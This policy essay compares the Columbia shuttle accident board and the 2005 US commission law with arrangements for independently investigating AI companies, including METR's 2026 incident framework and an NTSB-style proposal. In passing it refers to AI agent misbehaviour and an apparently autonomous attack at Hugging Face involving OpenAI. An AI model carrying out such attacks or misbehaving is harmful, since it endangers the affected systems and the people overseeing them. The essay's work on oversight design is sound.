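In 2005 Congress passed rules for commissions that investigate human space flight incidents. The rules, now in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, deal with all four controls and are an example of such safeguards in law.

The law tells a commission to find the cause of the incident and to report anything else it considers important, "whether or not" it relates to that incident. A clause like this would have let the Hugging Face investigators look into training. But a wider inquiry takes longer, and a company that can't predict where reviewers will look has more reason to refuse them access, especially if they might look at how it trains its models.

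A sponsor could get round the clause by choosing members who would never use it, or would use it only in the sponsor's favour. The right to amend a question therefore does little without some limit on the sponsor's choice of members. Reviewers who can't get that right can still follow the easier rule that Kalkar and colleagues proposed, which is to state what they left out.

Under the 2005 law, the president appoints a commission of 15. Four leaders of Congress, two from each chamber, each supply a list of candidates, and the president may choose one person from each list. Federal employees, members of Congress and anyone with a NASA contract may not serve. These rules would have excluded every member who started the Columbia investigation except Gehman, because the other seven, several of whom were professional accident investigators, held government posts. Excluding everyone with a possible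 conflict of interest can also exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

The lists are also a weak check, because they supply at most four of the 15 members and the president chooses the rest. Approval from such a group is weak evidence even if all its members are honest, as the calculation for a ministry's hand-picked panel showed. The president might also want the same reassuring answer as NASA. The US commission on AI shows that dividing the appointments among more people does not help if they all agree on the main point. FACA's balance requirement helps only if somebody enforces it before the group has finished.

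NASA's 2003 plan contained a simpler safeguard that may have worked better than either. It assigned most of the seats to holders of particular posts in other agencies years before the accident, so O'Keefe could not choose those members for their opinions about it. Whoever writes the list of posts can still favour agencies with a similar outlook, and the original board included many military officers. Gehman's power to add members partly corrected that imbalance.

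Time is easier to guarantee than good membership. The Columbia board had no deadline after 18 February, and the 2005 law lets commissions subpoena witnesses and documents. The obvious drawback for NASA was delay, which may be a bigger problem in AI because companies replace their models every few months and a report may arrive after the model it describes is out of use. METR accepts that a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish basic facts.

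A sponsor that has promised access can still answer slowly, or send many documents but leave out the important ones. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made more than 600 written requests to NASA and tracked each one in a database. The member who made a request had to either sign that the answer was satisfactory or send it back. Random sampling, which exposed the gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts, is another useful check.

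Employees may fear for their jobs if they talk to investigators. The board promised witnesses confidentiality, took their statements without an oath, and let only its 13 members and a few staff read them. This made the investigation less open, because the board had to redact witness information before publication. It also left questions of personal blame to NASA and Congress. That was probably a good trade-off for a safety investigation, but it would be a poor one for an inquiry into whether an executive had lied.

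The Columbia board resolved to release its report to Congress, the White House, NASA, the public and the astronauts' families at the same time, so NASA had no chance to publish a reassuring summary first. Publication by default is hardest on sponsors with trade secrets or security problems, who can weaken it by defining "confidential" broadly. The best safeguard against this so far is the right METR obtained from Anthropic in October 2026 to question a redaction in public without revealing the redacted material.

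Disclosing the terms of a review takes very little effort by comparison. Readers of METR's reports know about the vetoes, the redactions and the silent exit only because METR described them. But disclosing the terms in the final report is useless if the sponsor can block the report. The terms, or at least the existence of the review, need to be public from the start, as Anthropic allowed for the Opus 4.6 review.

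### A signed disagreement

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had the right to publish minority reports, which led to a supplement by one member, Brigadier General Duane Deal, in its *Report Volume II* (2003). Deal, who had worked on a dozen space and aircraft accident investigations, wrote that he did not want to refute any part of the main report. He objected that his colleagues had listed some serious problems only as "observations", which he expected NASA to ignore as it had ignored stronger advice before.

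Deal gave examples that would otherwise have got less attention. He described a manager at the Kennedy Space Center who discouraged inspectors from making unscheduled checks of shuttle hardware. According to testimony, the manager threatened those who did, even after one of them had found equipment marked "ground test only" on a shuttle. Four other members helped Deal with the text, so he was not alone in his worries.

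Separate statements have drawbacks. A sponsor can quote one as proof that the experts disagree and use that to justify delay. Members may also try less hard to agree on a common text if they can each write their own. But a unanimous report from 15 people can reflect either real agreement or a minority that gave up, while a published dissent at least lets readers see that some members disagreed.

A sponsor can most easily avoid a dissent by appointing nobody likely to write one. A right to dissent would have changed little on Team B, because no member is on record as thinking the official estimate was too alarming. A sponsor can also make a dissent hard to find. Deal's supplement came out in October, two months after the main report, at the front of a volume of technical appendices. A note on the opening page gave the first volume precedence wherever the two conflicted.

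Independence also does not ensure that anyone acts on a report. Boehlert said at the September hearing that NASA might already be rushing to meet unrealistic launch dates, and that it was "trumpeting" changes to its safety organisation that did not address the problems the board had found.

### Reviewers of AI companies

The same questions apply to AI: who picks and pays the reviewer, who sets the scope, and who releases the report? The arrangements in place in late 2026 differ, but most leave at least one of these roles to the company.

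METR's July 2026 framework for investigating incidents is most detailed on scope and access. As The Decoder describes it, companies would keep a systematic record of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in depth. Investigators would try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred before. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of the training data to test whether the behaviour changed. They would also judge whether the company's planned fix would address the cause.

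The framework is weaker on who appoints the investigators. METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations "or at least review them in depth", and the second option could let a company investigate itself and invite comments afterwards. As The Decoder presents it, the company would also decide which incidents were serious enough to investigate. This discretion would make the framework less effective at the companies that most need it, though it is understandable in a proposal that companies have to accept voluntarily.

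Payment is less of a problem for METR than for most reviewers. METR's *Updates* records funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR can refuse companies' fees. A smaller evaluator without such donors may not be able to. Even METR cannot buy access to a company's files.

The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in the autumn have better access than earlier reviewers, and some also have much better publication rights. But both companies still choose whom to admit, so either could avoid criticism by replacing an evaluator with someone more agreeable when the arrangement comes up for renewal, without censoring anyone.

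The auditing schemes in *Outsider Oversight* and *Frontier AI Auditing* would make reviewers less dependent on the companies, and Senator Blumenthal's bill would make independent audits compulsory. How much these schemes achieve will depend on the details. A public register of approved auditors, for instance, would keep out incompetent ones, but if companies could pick anyone on it, the auditors would still be competing for their business. Random assignment would solve that but might give a company an auditor who does not understand its systems.

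A compulsory audit can also be too narrow. If the law requires an auditor to check only whether a company has followed its own safety policy, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance with a bad policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors write those policies themselves. An audit of whether the policy is adequate would be more useful but more open to dispute, because experts disagree about what adequate means and the auditor's own views would matter more.

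The most ambitious idea is a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the US. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for one in a September 2026 article. They complained that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. They also said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it.

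Arnold and Llerena propose that the government choose and pay the investigators, who could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Companies would have no veto. To safeguard companies, the proposal would legally protect some confidential information, assign each investigation to a single agency, and require a clear trigger before an investigation could open.

They also want investigations to be "bound to the incident", but the Columbia case suggests some caution. The 2003 board produced its most important findings by going beyond the incident, and the 2005 law deliberately allows later commissions to do the same. An AI investigator confined to one attack might have to ignore a pattern across several, as the Hugging Face team did. Companies would reasonably object to an unlimited search of their files. A possible compromise is to let investigators widen the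 scope if they publish their reasons.

An AI equivalent of the NTSB would also need access to preserved evidence. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records after a crash, and in 2003 NASA locked the doors of mission control while staff copied the flight data. In AI, the evidence would include the model itself, which the Hugging Face investigators could not run. A law would have to require companies to keep such a model and provide somewhere safe to test it.

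A government investigator would also have a sponsor. Whoever appoints the agency's head and sets its budget could make it timid, and a government that wants its AI companies to stay ahead has some reason to do so. Fixed terms and a duty to publish would help, though the people these rules are meant to restrain could repeal them.

For now, independent scrutiny depends largely on political pressure. After the attack, a coalition of AI policy groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation "with the support of independent auditors", according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. The announcement does not specify who would choose the auditors. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions with answers due by 1 October and planned a Senate subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks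 fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

Congress had two advantages with NASA that it lacks with OpenAI: it funds NASA, and it objected to the board's charter within a week of the accident. The public argument over OpenAI's terms for METR and Redwood came mostly in September, after their report was out. Legislators who want to change the terms of the next investigation will probably have to ask in the first few days, while the company still needs an investigator.
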